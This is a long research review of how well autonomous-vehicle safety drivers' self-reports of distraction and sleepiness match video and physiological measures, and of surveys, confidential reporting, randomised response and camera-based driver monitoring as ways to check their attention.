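A driver whose self-report conflicts with the footage may be mistaken rather than lying. The two German studies help to tell these apart, because many of the errors did not benefit the drivers.

Drivers most likely left grooming out of their reports because they forgot about it. They had little motive to hide wiping their noses, yet they mentioned it in only 19 of 147 cases. People often do such things without thinking, whereas making a phone call or smoking a cigarette takes longer and requires a decision.

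Drivers also misremembered when things happened. In Kreusslein and colleagues' interviews, they reported 196 activities that did not appear in the relevant half hour of video, nearly half of everything they reported. The camera may have missed some of these, and coders cannot see someone thinking hard. But people who want to look good do not usually invent distractions, and many drivers were probably reporting things they had done earlier in the trip, such as tuning the radio. Participants in the van study said they found it hard to tell whether something had happened in the last 30 minutes or earlier.

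Some of the largest discrepancies arose because participants misunderstood the question. Some of Petzoldt and Utesch's participants reported eating for 15 minutes when they had been chewing gum. Others reported a 30-minute conversation with a passenger, which the researchers coded as several conversations because they started a new one whenever nobody replied for about ten seconds. People who had adjusted the radio a few times reported spending up to five minutes on it, apparently by guessing how long each adjustment took and multiplying.

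Concealment is harder to show. Drivers who were hiding what they did would mainly omit illegal or embarrassing activities, and would seldom report activities that the video does not show. Hand-held phoning fits this pattern, with nine omissions and one extra report. But the category included picking up or merely holding the phone, which Kreusslein and colleagues think drivers probably counted as texting. Drivers might also want to hide reading messages, yet they reported it 24 times, twice as often as the videos showed it.

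In the American data, drivers who considered non-driving tasks risky were less likely to report doing them (a correlation of −0.49), but perceived risk was more weakly correlated with what drivers actually did (−0.25). Some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they thought was right. Others may have made an honest mistake, inferring their behaviour from their opinions because they had no clear memory of the year.

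The same distinctions apply when comparing a safety driver's account with footage. A driver's failure to mention a two-second reach for sunglasses is weak evidence of dishonesty. But memory or the wording of the question is unlikely to explain why a driver left out a ten-minute video call from an hour earlier.

### How well people rate their own sleepiness

Sleepiness is easier to compare with measurements because it leaves physical signs. Researchers designed the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) with this in mind. *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, a first-hand account of that work, describes early laboratory tests in which sleep-deprived people missed signals when their eyes rolled slowly and their brain activity changed. The scale's highest point represents an overpowering sleepiness that anyone should recognise.

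Average ratings follow the physical signs. Figalová and colleagues also recorded brain activity on their test track, and the recordings agreed with the sleepiness ratings. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, nine drivers rated their sleepiness at 3.2 on average after a normal night and 7.6 after a night without sleep, when they also drifted out of their lane nearly four times as often.

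Single ratings are much less dependable. In *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives*, Gaspar and Carney (2023) asked 90 people to stay awake all day and then drive 150 miles at night in a simulator. Participants rated themselves on the KSS four times during the study. Assistants checked video of the minute before each rating, frame by frame, to measure how much of that time the driver's eyes were fully closed. The researchers sorted both measures into low, moderate and high drowsiness, counting eye closure for more than a quarter of the minute as high.

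| Driver's own rating | Low by eye closure | Moderate by eye closure | High by eye closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (128 ratings) | 32 | 80 | 16 |
| Moderate (100 ratings) | 17 | 65 | 18 |
| High (101 ratings) | 7 | 64 | 30 |

On 96 of the 128 occasions when drivers rated their drowsiness as low, their eye closure indicated a moderate or high level. Drivers also overestimated their drowsiness, and most of those who felt very sleepy were only moderately drowsy by this measure. Still, drivers who felt alert were less likely to be dangerously sleepy than those who felt very sleepy. Eye closure indicated high drowsiness for about 13% of low ratings and 30% of high ones.

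These drivers had been awake since early morning and were driving through the night, so many of them were bound to be drowsy regardless of how they rated themselves. A low drowsiness rating from a rested person at midday is more likely to be correct. Eye closure is also an imperfect measure of drowsiness. The drivers' ratings were related to how much they weaved within their lane, but eye closure was not reliably related to weaving, so the drivers may have noticed something that the eye-closure measure missed.

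Drivers also acted on how sleepy they felt. Gaspar and Carney found that self-rated sleepiness was the main predictor of whether someone stopped for a break, while eye closure did not predict it. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives*, a summary of the same experiment, about half the participants took no break. A company that relies on safety drivers to ask for a break when they need one also depends on the drivers' own sense of how sleepy they are.

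Professional driving experience does not seem to make people better judges of their sleepiness, and it may make them worse. *Are professional drivers less sleepy than non-professional drivers?* (2017) compared 11 young professionals with 15 other drivers in a simulator. The professionals rated themselves as less sleepy but blinked for longer and crossed the lane markings more often, both signs of sleepiness. They may have become so used to being tired that they no longer noticed it, or wanted to seem able to cope. They also drove faster, which could account for some of the line crossings. The professionals drove heavy vehicles for a living (Anund, Fors and Ahlström, *Sleepiness and the effect on driving*) and had no automated system to supervise.

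### Catching a wandering mind

Researchers can interrupt drivers to ask whether their minds are on the road. In a typical experiment, a tone called a probe sounds at intervals, and participants report what they were thinking about just before it. The main reason for using probes, according to *Relationship between workload and mind-wandering in simulated driving*, is that people are usually unaware that their minds are wandering. A probe can therefore reveal a lapse that the driver would never have reported unprompted, and the driver has to remember only the last few seconds instead of a whole shift.

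In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017) had people drive the same dull simulated freeway for 20 minutes at a time, twice a day for five days, and used probes to ask whether their minds had wandered. Participants often reported mind wandering, and its frequency did not reliably change from day to day. Estimates for other tasks range from 24% to 60% of the time, according to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

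*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) describes an experiment that came closer to a safety driver's job. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot as it avoided obstacles, spending 45 minutes with a more reliable version and 45 minutes with a less reliable one. They reported whether they were concentrating or thinking about something else. Their minds wandered about as often with either version. If this also holds in test vehicles, a company cannot assume that a driver who knows the software is faulty will keep thinking about the road.

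None of these experiments probed people supervising an automated car. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* studied partially automated driving in a simulator, but participants estimated after each block what percentage of their thoughts had been unrelated to driving. Such estimates depend on memory and probably miss episodes that the person never noticed. Answers to probes are also self-reports, and no recording exists to confirm them.

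### Do these findings apply to safety drivers?

Safety drivers may well report more accurately than the motorists in these studies. Their employers train them and give them rules about phones and other distractions, so they should be less likely to misunderstand a question about non-driving tasks. In the American study, much of the behaviour that drivers failed to report may have been eating and drinking, which few motorists regard as breaking a rule. A supervisor can also ask safety drivers about the past five minutes instead of the past year. Many safety drivers know that a camera may be recording them, which discourages lapses and false denials.

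The motorists risked very little by telling the truth, but their reports were still incomplete. Safety+Health's *CMV drivers understate their sleepiness levels* describes research that suggests how a threat to someone's job can affect their answers. The researchers compared 37 commercial drivers who had sleep apnoea, a disorder that disturbs breathing during sleep, to 74 patients who were not drivers but whose sleep was about equally disturbed. The drivers rated their sleepiness three points lower on a 24-point scale than the other patients did, and the researchers suspected that the drivers feared losing their licences.

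However, professional drivers do sometimes admit to being tired. In *An on-road study of sleepiness in split shifts among city bus drivers*, 5 of 18 drivers rated themselves 8 or higher on the KSS while driving an instrumented bus. They were telling researchers about the effects of a shift pattern, which is safer than admitting carelessness to an employer.

Safety drivers may also lose a clue to their own sleepiness. The simulator ratings suggest that people judge how sleepy they are partly by how badly they are steering, which a safety driver can't do while the ADS is steering.

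Rules and cameras can make safety drivers' denials true more often without making them more informative. If 5 out of 100 safety drivers use a phone during a shift and all 100 deny it, 95 of the denials are true, a far higher share than among the motorists who said "never". But anyone who knew the 5% figure would already have put the chance that a given driver stayed off the phone at 95%, and the denial doesn't change that. In the American study, the answers at least separated drivers who did it a lot from those who did it less.

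None of these studies compared safety drivers' own reports of their attention with footage of them at work, so we don't know how much the two differ. The Swedish shuttle study came closest, since its operators rated their sleepiness and wore eye-tracking glasses, but being sleepy is different from skipping a necessary glance. A direct comparison would ask drivers about a specific part of a shift, then have someone who had not seen their answers review the video of that part. A company that films its safety drivers and surveys them during shifts, as Waymo's framework recommends for sleepiness, would already have most of the data.

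## Collecting more honest reports from drivers and colleagues

A company can't make drivers notice every lapse, but it decides what happens to those who report one. Drivers usually find it easier to keep quiet if they could lose pay or standing by admitting a lapse. Waymo offers a break to drivers who report fatigue in its survey, and since 1976 US aviation has had a reporting scheme that limits penalties. Companies can also ask a colleague who was in the car, or use a survey method that conceals each driver's answer.

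### Waymo's fatigue survey

The survey that Favaro and colleagues recommend asks about sleepiness and works in four steps.

1. On starting or resuming supervision, drivers rate their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on the KSS.
2. A rating of 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher is a cue to consider an extra break, though drivers may also take one at a lower rating.
3. After the break, the driver receives a prompt to fill in a follow-up survey.
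4. If the driver is no more alert, the supervisor may get in touch and offer help. Supervisors may also move a very tired driver to other work.

Employers are not supposed to treat drivers' self-ratings as a measure of performance. Favaro and colleagues reason that drivers would otherwise claim to be more alert than they were. Software and trained observers produce the formal drowsiness ratings separately, from video of the driver. Favaro and colleagues hope the alternative work, which is off the road, will help drivers feel appreciated for speaking up.

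Under these rules, drivers lose little by admitting they are tired, but they may still see a risk. Elsewhere in the framework, drivers with frequent or severe fatigue face reassessment before they can work alone. If the fatigue continues despite support, they may lose permission to operate the vehicles. Favaro and colleagues also write that fatigue during a shift can be a sign that the driver did not prepare properly. They do not suggest using survey answers to impose these consequences. But the supervisor who receives a rating of 7 may also decide whether a driver has a fatigue problem, so a cautious driver might enter a 5 instead.

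The survey can miss fatigue because of when drivers take it. A driver who fills it in at the start of a stint rates the previous five minutes, which may have been a break. The Swedish shuttle operators became about one point sleepier over an hour, so a driver who honestly enters a 5 could reach the threshold while driving, with no further survey to record it. Favaro told Axios for *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* that drivers need self-assessments before, during and after a shift, which would help. Fatigue may also discourage drivers from answering at all. Favaro and colleagues list low motivation for optional activities, including assessing one's own fatigue, among its symptoms.

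The survey is a sensible design, but there is no public evidence of how well it works. Favaro and colleagues publish no results from it, and their only chart of ratings over a shift is an invented illustration. They do not report how many drivers respond, how often ratings reach 6, how many drivers then take a break, or whether the break helps. They suggest comparing drivers' ratings with the automated fatigue monitor's, but give no such comparison.

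Anyone judging a company that runs a similar survey should ask for those figures. If drivers never give high ratings on night shifts, that would suggest they don't trust the survey. If they give only a few, the company may just have good schedules, as may have been the case at the Swedish shuttle site.

### A second person in the car

A colleague in the car might report a lapse that the driver missed or wanted to hide. In 2018, safety drivers typically worked in pairs, according to Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018). One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other monitored the software on a laptop and took notes. GM Authority (2018) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, kept two people in each car at all times. Uber had switched from two operators to one before its fatal crash in Tempe.

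In *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends at least two people during early-stage testing, mainly to reduce the driver's workload. The second person can take notes, talk to the control centre and point out hazards while the driver concentrates on safety. This would be useful even if the second person never noticed that the driver was drowsy.

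Waymo found that second specialists were an insufficient check on fatigue. Favaro and colleagues base this on early investigations and on listening sessions, which identified several problems:

- The second person sits beside the driver, facing forward, without a clear view of the driver's face, and may be busy with other tasks.
- Drivers took pride in not seeming tired in front of a colleague, and were reluctant to report someone they felt close to.
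- Drivers tended to time their extra breaks around the other person's needs instead of their own.
- Drivers tended to assume that everything was fine until their colleague said otherwise, so they felt less responsible for noticing their own fatigue.
- The second person also has to stay alert, which is hard if the only task is to watch the driver.

Favaro and colleagues do not report how many people took part in the sessions or how common each problem was. Waymo also benefits from the finding, because one-person crews are cheaper. But the company still recommends pairing new drivers with a second specialist, and laboratory experiments support the claim that people do less when they share a monitoring task.

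In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 36 people, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people who had been told that a partner was responsible for the same checks fully checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not reliably more than one person working alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as often as the solo participants, and independently of the other. Sharing the task therefore seems to have roughly halved the possible gain from adding a second person, although the study was too small to measure this precisely.

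How well people monitor automation together depends partly on whether they expect anyone to look at their individual work. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people who shared the task found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the problem.

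Cymek and colleagues separated the people in each pair with partitions and told them not to talk, whereas a colleague in a test vehicle can warn the driver about a cyclist. A second person is probably worth having while the software is immature and there is a lot to record. But a company's statement that two people were on board is weak evidence that either was attentive, unless the company also gave them separate duties and checked how well each performed them. Pride and loyalty discourage people from reporting that a driver was nodding off, so such a report deserves considerable weight, and the lack of one is little evidence that the driver was alert.

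### How aviation collects admissions

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) describes the crash as the catalyst for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the agency launched with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in April 1976. According to the FAA, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can use the system to report incidents they were involved in or saw.

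The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975, but decided it would work better if NASA handled the reports. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), this was because NASA was an independent third party with no enforcement role. NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a database. People who report also get limited protection from penalties. According to AVweb's *NASA Forms*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if the violation was inadvertent and not criminal, and the pilot reported it within 10 days.

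The main benefit of confidential reports is that people explain what happened. NASA argues in *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* that these reports can often show why a person made a mistake. Researchers have used them to study fatigue and how crews work with automation. A similar report from a safety driver might explain why she picked up her phone, which footage alone would not.

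Voluntary reports are much less useful for measuring how often something happens. A rise in reports could mean that people are making more mistakes or that they have become more willing to admit them. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that NASA does not verify the reports. NASA treats the totals as minimum figures, according to a statement quoted in *aviation safety reporting system*, doc.surf's copy of a wiki article. For example, people reported 34,404 altitude overshoots between 1988 and 1994, so at least roughly that many occurred, but the true number is unknown.

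NASA tried to fill this gap with a separate survey that asked pilots how many safety events of various types they had experienced, so that it could calculate rates and trends. But Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported that a review had judged the data unsuitable for that purpose. Surveying people systematically instead of waiting for them to volunteer reports therefore does not guarantee a usable rate.

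Developers could adapt the aviation scheme for safety drivers by having an outside body receive the reports and remove the names. This would go further than the channels Favaro and colleagues describe, which include supervisors, anonymous surveys and Waymo's own programme for safety concerns. As well as a regulator's promise of leniency, the scheme would need the employer's agreement not to punish drivers for what they reported, because many drivers worry more about their employer than about the regulator.

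The aviation rules, if copied exactly, would protect a driver who reported a microsleep but probably not one who chose to read a message, since they cover only inadvertent violations. A developer that wanted drivers to report phone use would have to extend the protection, at the risk of seeming to tolerate it. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because a company with 30 drivers could probably work out who had reported a late takeover at a particular junction, even without a name on the report.

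### Hiding each answer with a die

Randomised response, which dates from 1965, lets researchers estimate how many people in a group have done something without learning whether any particular person has. In the forced-response version, respondents are sometimes told at random which answer to give.

Suppose a researcher asks 200 safety drivers, "Did you use a personal phone while the ADS was driving during your last shift?" Before answering, each driver rolls a die in private. Drivers who roll a 1 must answer "yes", those who roll a 6 must answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the driver rolled a 1.

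If 30% of the drivers say "yes", that makes 60 people. About 33 of the 200 will have rolled a 1, which leaves 27 truthful "yes" answers among the roughly 133 drivers who had to tell the truth. The estimated rate of phone use is 27 out of 133, or about 20%. As a formula,

share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6 × true rate),

so the true rate is

(0.30 − 1/6) ÷ 4/6 = 0.20.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, also give a formula for the sampling error. The standard error is

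√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 199) ÷ 4/6 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 30%. Had all 200 drivers answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been just under 3 points. With the die, the researcher would need about 590 drivers to be equally precise. Few companies have that many safety drivers.

The die protects drivers only partly. In this example, a driver who says "yes" has about a 56% chance of having used a phone, compared with 20% for drivers in general. An employer could not prove phone use from that answer but might suspect it. Drivers should therefore roll a physical die where nobody else can see it, and an outsider should keep the individual answers.

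The estimate also depends on drivers following instructions. Someone who has never touched a phone at work may dislike having to say "yes" after rolling a 1. If the true rate is 20% but half the drivers who roll a 1 answer "no" anyway, only about 22% of the group will say "yes", and the formula will estimate the rate at only 7.5%.

### When researchers checked the answers

Early reviews of randomised response were encouraging. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, by Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, combined 6 studies that checked individual answers against the truth with 32 that compared survey methods. On average, randomised response produced more valid data than the alternatives. Höglinger and Jann point out that the results varied widely and mostly came from interviews and paper questionnaires. Results from newer studies of online surveys have been less favourable.

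Höglinger and Jann ran their own test with 6,152 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played one of two dice games for $2 and could cheat by falsely claiming to have won. In one game, they predicted a roll but kept the prediction to themselves, so nobody could identify the cheats. The researchers could still estimate how many people cheated, because only one prediction in six should be right. In the other game, players had to roll a six on a digital die, so it was obvious that the researchers could check their claims. The researchers later asked participants whether they had reported their result honestly.

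Some participants answered directly, and others used forced response, with hidden instructions on a screen instead of a die. Another group used the crosswise model, in which people consider a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and reveal only whether their two answers are the same or different.

| Method | Estimated cheating in the private prediction game (actual rate about 25%) | Estimated cheating in the checkable game (actual rate about 5%) |
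|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Under 5% | About 5% |
| Forced response | Under 5% | Slightly below zero |
| Crosswise model | About 15% | About 13% |

Forced response did no better than asking directly. Its impossible negative estimate shows that some people ignored the instruction to give the incriminating answer. The crosswise model looks better in the private game, but partly because it wrongly counted about 11% of the honest players there as cheats. In the other game, it wrongly counted about 12%. Such errors would be a serious problem in estimating how common a rare lapse is. If 5% of safety drivers had used a phone, false positives at that rate would add about 11 points to the estimate.

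Supporters of the crosswise model dispute how much such errors matter. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) argue that random answers do not explain the results of an extended version. Höglinger and Jann acknowledge that their participants and the small sum at stake may not be typical, and that other designs may work better. Safety drivers would have more to lose from an honest answer than those participants did, which could make them value the protection more or trust it less.

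The direct answers may be more useful to an employer. When asked directly, only about 10% of the people who cheated in the private game admitted it, compared with about 70% in the game where the researchers could check. The two groups may have differed, since people willing to cheat when someone might notice are unusual. Still, the gap fits the idea that people are more candid when they know a record exists. A company that films its drivers may get more honest answers by reminding them of the camera than by having them roll a die.

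### Stopping a tired driver or counting lapses

A supervisor needs to know quickly which drivers are tired in order to stop them from driving. A short KSS survey works for this if drivers also complete it during long stints and can take a break without losing pay. The supervisor should act on a high rating but not treat a low one as proof of alertness, because drivers in the night-time simulator study often rated themselves as less drowsy than their eyes suggested. Scheduled breaks help because drivers don't have to admit they are tired to get one. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests 15 minutes for every two hours of automated operation as a starting point, and notes that US law generally treats short rest breaks as paid time.

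To estimate how common lapses are, an outside researcher should ask every driver about a specific behaviour during a recent shift and report only group totals. A direct question is the better default because randomised response requires about three times as many drivers and may not make them more honest. A company that wants to try randomised response could first ask about something its records already show, such as whether a driver used a work device during the shift, and compare the estimate with those records. Confidential reports can help explain why the lapses happen.

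## Watching the driver with cameras and alertness checks

A camera pointed at a safety driver's face can record a lapse that the driver never noticed or would rather not mention. A driver monitoring system combines the camera with software that analyses the images as they arrive, so someone can also act while the car is still moving. These systems are fairly good at detecting that a driver has looked down or closed her eyes for several seconds, but much worse at detecting that a driver who is looking straight ahead has stopped thinking about the road.

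### From an infrared picture to an alert

Many ordinary cars estimate tiredness from the way the driver steers, which doesn't work when the ADS is steering. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) advises against judging drivers by anything the automation controls. A test vehicle therefore needs a sensor aimed at the person, usually a camera.

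1. An infrared camera near the steering wheel films the driver's face by day and night. The one in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), a simulator study, took 60 pictures a second.
2. Software finds the face and marks points on it, called landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw.
3. From the landmarks, it calculates which way the head is facing. Better systems also estimate where the eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids are open.
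4. It adds up how long the eyes have been off the road or closed, and compares the total with a threshold.
5. If the total passes the threshold, the car sounds a tone, flashes a light or vibrates the seat. Some systems also send a video clip to a supervisor.

Step 3 matters because people look away in two ways. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, calls them "owl" movements, where the head turns, and "lizard" movements, where the head stays still and only the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who lowers only her eyes to look at a phone in her lap.

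Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets out what a system must detect for a car to earn points.

| Driver's state | Sign the system must detect |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road ahead lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distractions | Glances away totalling 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
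| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

The system must react to drowsiness by the time the driver's self-rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) passes 7, or use an equivalent measure. Camera-based drowsiness detection is therefore usually judged against drivers' own ratings of how sleepy they are.

European Union rules require a new car to warn a driver who has been looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, but allow it to wait 6 seconds at lower speeds, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a report for Britain's vehicle standards agency. A car driving through a town at 40 km/h travels about 67 metres in 6 seconds. The rules are for people driving their own cars, and a developer testing an unproven ADS can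 set a shorter limit. If a company reports that its cameras raised no distraction alerts, readers also need to know how long a driver had to look away to trigger one.

### How accurate are they?

Deans and colleagues looked for independent evidence of how well commercial systems perform and found none. In the academic research they summarise, camera-based systems detected drowsiness with 72% to 99.6% accuracy. Most of those figures came from laboratories, and many of the datasets showed people acting, for instance pretending to yawn. Manufacturers' own figures are hard to interpret. Seeing Machines claims that its Guardian system cuts fatigue-related events by 93%, but Deans and colleagues note that the company does not say how it got that figure.

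A drowsiness detector can score well if its test is very easy. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) describes software that detects closed eyes from the ratio of an eye's height to its width. The software was correct 92% of the time, with false alarms in 6% of instances and misses in about 3%. The test involved ten people sitting at a computer with an ordinary webcam, so the results are weak evidence of how well the software would work on a tired driver in changing sunlight.

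Euro NCAP's checks come closer to an independent test. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver on a track watches the road for four seconds, then looks at a chosen spot, such as the passenger footwell, or closes both eyes. The laboratory checks whether the warning comes in time. Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the spots that the manufacturer claims the system covers, and the driver wears a randomly chosen accessory that may hide part of the face. Drowsiness is harder to act out, so that assessment relies mainly on a dossier from the manufacturer, though Euro NCAP may investigate further. A good score is therefore decent evidence that a system responds to a deliberate glance at the footwell, but weaker evidence that it would detect a driver getting drowsy after four hours at work.

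The required detection rates are also lower than many would expect. Euro NCAP requires systems to detect 40% of cases of drowsiness, microsleep and sleep, and 80% of long distractions, according to Deans and colleagues. It is stricter about false alerts, allowing one per 2 hours of driving for drowsiness, one per 20 hours for distraction and one per 100 hours for microsleeps. Deans and colleagues suggest the aim may be to stop annoyed drivers from switching the system off.

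With 40% detection, a driver who has one microsleep during a shift has a 60% chance of triggering no alert. If she has three, and the system is equally likely to miss each, it has about a 22% chance (0.6³) of missing them all. Some systems will do much better than the minimum, but a company that cites a shift without alerts as evidence that the driver was alert should be able to provide its system's detection rate.

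It should also know how much of the shift the camera could cover. Euro NCAP's protocol allows a system to stop working when the driver wears very dark sunglasses or a hat, or has a hand on top of the steering wheel, provided the car informs the driver. Some products cannot monitor certain people at all, and Deans and colleagues quote one manufacturer's warning that its system does not work for people with one eye or white eyebrows. If a log records alerts but not these gaps, a driver whose camera was blocked will appear attentive.

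Working out what a driver is looking at takes more precision than detecting that her eyes are off the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (2026) tested eye-tracking glasses by asking a driver to look at another vehicle's number plate in 41 road scenes. The average error was 4.58 degrees, which is about 1.6 metres at a distance of 20 metres and 3.2 metres at 40. The size of the offset varied between sessions. With errors that large, a recording could show that the driver was looking towards the kerb, but not whether she was looking at a child or the parked van beside the child. The test used one driver, and a dashboard camera may perform differently.

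### A wandering mind behind open eyes

EU rules on distraction warnings cover only looking away from the road. Deans and colleagues explain that regulators left out cognitive distraction because the technology for detecting it was still immature. A driver who stares through the windscreen while thinking about an argument would stay within every distraction threshold in the table above.

A person's eyes give some clues to whether their mind is wandering. According to the review *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people whose minds wander while they look at a scene tend to blink more and look at fewer places for longer. Kwok, Kiefer and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-based detection of mind wandering during audio-guided panorama viewing*, trained software on such clues while 27 people looked at a city panorama and listened to an audio guide. Given one second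 of mind wandering and one second without it, the software would correctly tell which was which at least 80% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.80), compared with 50% for guessing. But people looking at a panorama have no traffic to follow, and traffic changes where drivers look regardless of what they are thinking.

Results from driving are modest. *EyeCue* (2026) combines gaze with video of the driver's view to detect cognitive distraction. Its test set had 242 attentive clips and 242 distracted ones, so guessing would be right half the time. When the researchers added a little random error to the gaze data, the software classified about 74% of clips correctly, which was close to its original performance. With more error, the accuracy fell to 71%. The original data came from an eye tracker accurate to within half a degree, much better than the glasses achieved on the road.

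Researchers usually train software to detect mind wandering by using probes, which interrupt people to ask about their attention. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving* used a probe every two to three minutes, and acknowledges that this may have cut some episodes of mind wandering short, since the average episode lasted about ten minutes in some studies. Software trained on the answers learns to predict what people say about their attention. It may remove the need to question a safety driver, but its accuracy still depends on how well other people reported their own attention.

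### Comparing the driver's head with the street

A driver can face forward and still fail to check a pedestrian at the side of the road. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) tried to detect this by comparing the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby people and vehicles. Seven people took turns playing the part of a safety driver for a total of 25 laps of a route in Sydney.

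An infrared camera filmed the driver, and software calculated how far the head was turned to the left or right. The car's cameras and laser scanner located pedestrians and vehicles up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. The researchers counted an object as observed if it lay within a narrow zone around the direction the driver's face was pointing, and gave half weight to objects in a slightly wider zone. They focused their analysis on a T-junction where the car turned into a busy street.

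The researchers then sorted the laps with K-means clustering, which divides data into a chosen number of groups, in this case two. The method starts with two central points, assigns each lap to the nearer one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. The clustering used separate results for vehicles and pedestrians. After several rounds, 15 laps fell into a group the researchers called regular attention and 10 into one they called low attention.

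K-means will produce two groups whether or not anyone was inattentive. Suppose drivers on six laps faced 62%, 60%, 58%, 50%, 49% and 47% of the objects around them. The method would put the last three in the lower group, even if 47% was enough to supervise safely. If the figures were 15%, 14%, 13%, 5%, 4% and 3%, it would put the first three in the upper group, even though those drivers had faced few of the objects. The researchers chose the labels "regular" and "low", and only a separate measure of attention could show that they are right.

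Gerling Konrad and colleagues also argue that their measure works because its results fit automation complacency. All seven drivers had regular attention on their first lap, and five had at least one low lap later. However, drivers on a second lap also know the junction, and may recognise the parked cars and see no need to turn towards them. They may also have moved their eyes instead of their heads, which the system could not detect. One driver had a large influence on the results, since the researchers' lap-by-lap table implies that 5 of the 10 low laps belong to the driver who did seven laps.

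A driver can also score poorly while supervising well. At 50 km/h, an object 15 metres ahead is about one second away. If a driver spotted a pedestrian at 40 metres, judged that the pedestrian was staying on the pavement and looked further up the road, that glance would not count. Detection errors affect the score too. On one lap, the driver appeared to have observed 100% of the pedestrians, but the car had detected only one, and the researchers suspect that nobody was there.

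The idea is still good, because where a driver needs to look depends on what is in the street. Researchers could validate it by having people who have not seen the scores rate the same laps from video, or by testing whether drivers respond more slowly to a planned hazard on low-scoring laps. Until then, the result shows only that drivers' head movements differed between laps, not that 40% of the laps were poorly supervised.

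### What happened when Google only recorded

Knowing they are on camera does not keep people attentive. The Google employees who tried the freeway prototype in 2012 and 2013 knew it was recording them, yet all had clear lapses and some slept. Favaro and colleagues add that the footage showed people using personal devices extensively and doing tasks that kept their hands off the wheel for long periods. These effects were evident within two weeks of regular use.

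Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions over 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15. Part of this gap exists because a longer session gives a person more chances to do something careless. If short sessions averaged 10 minutes, long ones averaged 45, and people were equally likely to lapse in any minute, the figure for long sessions would be about 41%. The higher actual figure suggests that people also became more careless as a drive went on, but Favaro and colleagues do not give the average session lengths needed to check this.

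The people in this trial were not professional safety drivers, but it is still good evidence that drivers can be inattentive even when they know about the camera. It probably matters more whether anyone is watching and what happens when they notice something.

### Waymo's live checks

Waymo's later framework adds trained remote staff who watch live or nearly live video of the driver from two cameras and respond to what they see. An automated system also monitors the driver's eyes and head and can alert the driver directly. The staff look for signs of drowsiness in the driver's eyes, face and body, and rate the driver on a five-level scale from not drowsy to extremely drowsy. For example, rubbing the face or fidgeting may show that a moderately drowsy driver is fighting sleep.

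When the software detects possible fatigue, it alerts the driver and sends the video to several raters, who judge it independently. When a single rater notices high fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor should act immediately while other raters check the judgement. In both cases, the raters should not know whether they are watching a suspected case or an ordinary one, because knowing could influence their judgement. A driver's own report of high fatigue takes priority over these checks.

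The supervisor contacts the driver and may suggest a break. In serious cases, someone can be sent to fetch the driver and vehicle. The raters can also note phone use, although the scale measures only drowsiness.

Favaro and colleagues also recommend short in-car tasks to keep drivers alert and to check on them. Drivers can comment on the car's behaviour or label things they see whenever they like. If they have done little for a while, an audible prompt may ask them about current driving conditions, and they answer by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. A driver who misses one prompt may get another, and missing the second may lead to a call from support staff, a live video check or an alarm. If the responses suggest severe fatigue, the car may have to pull over. The timing of the prompts varies so that experienced drivers cannot predict them.

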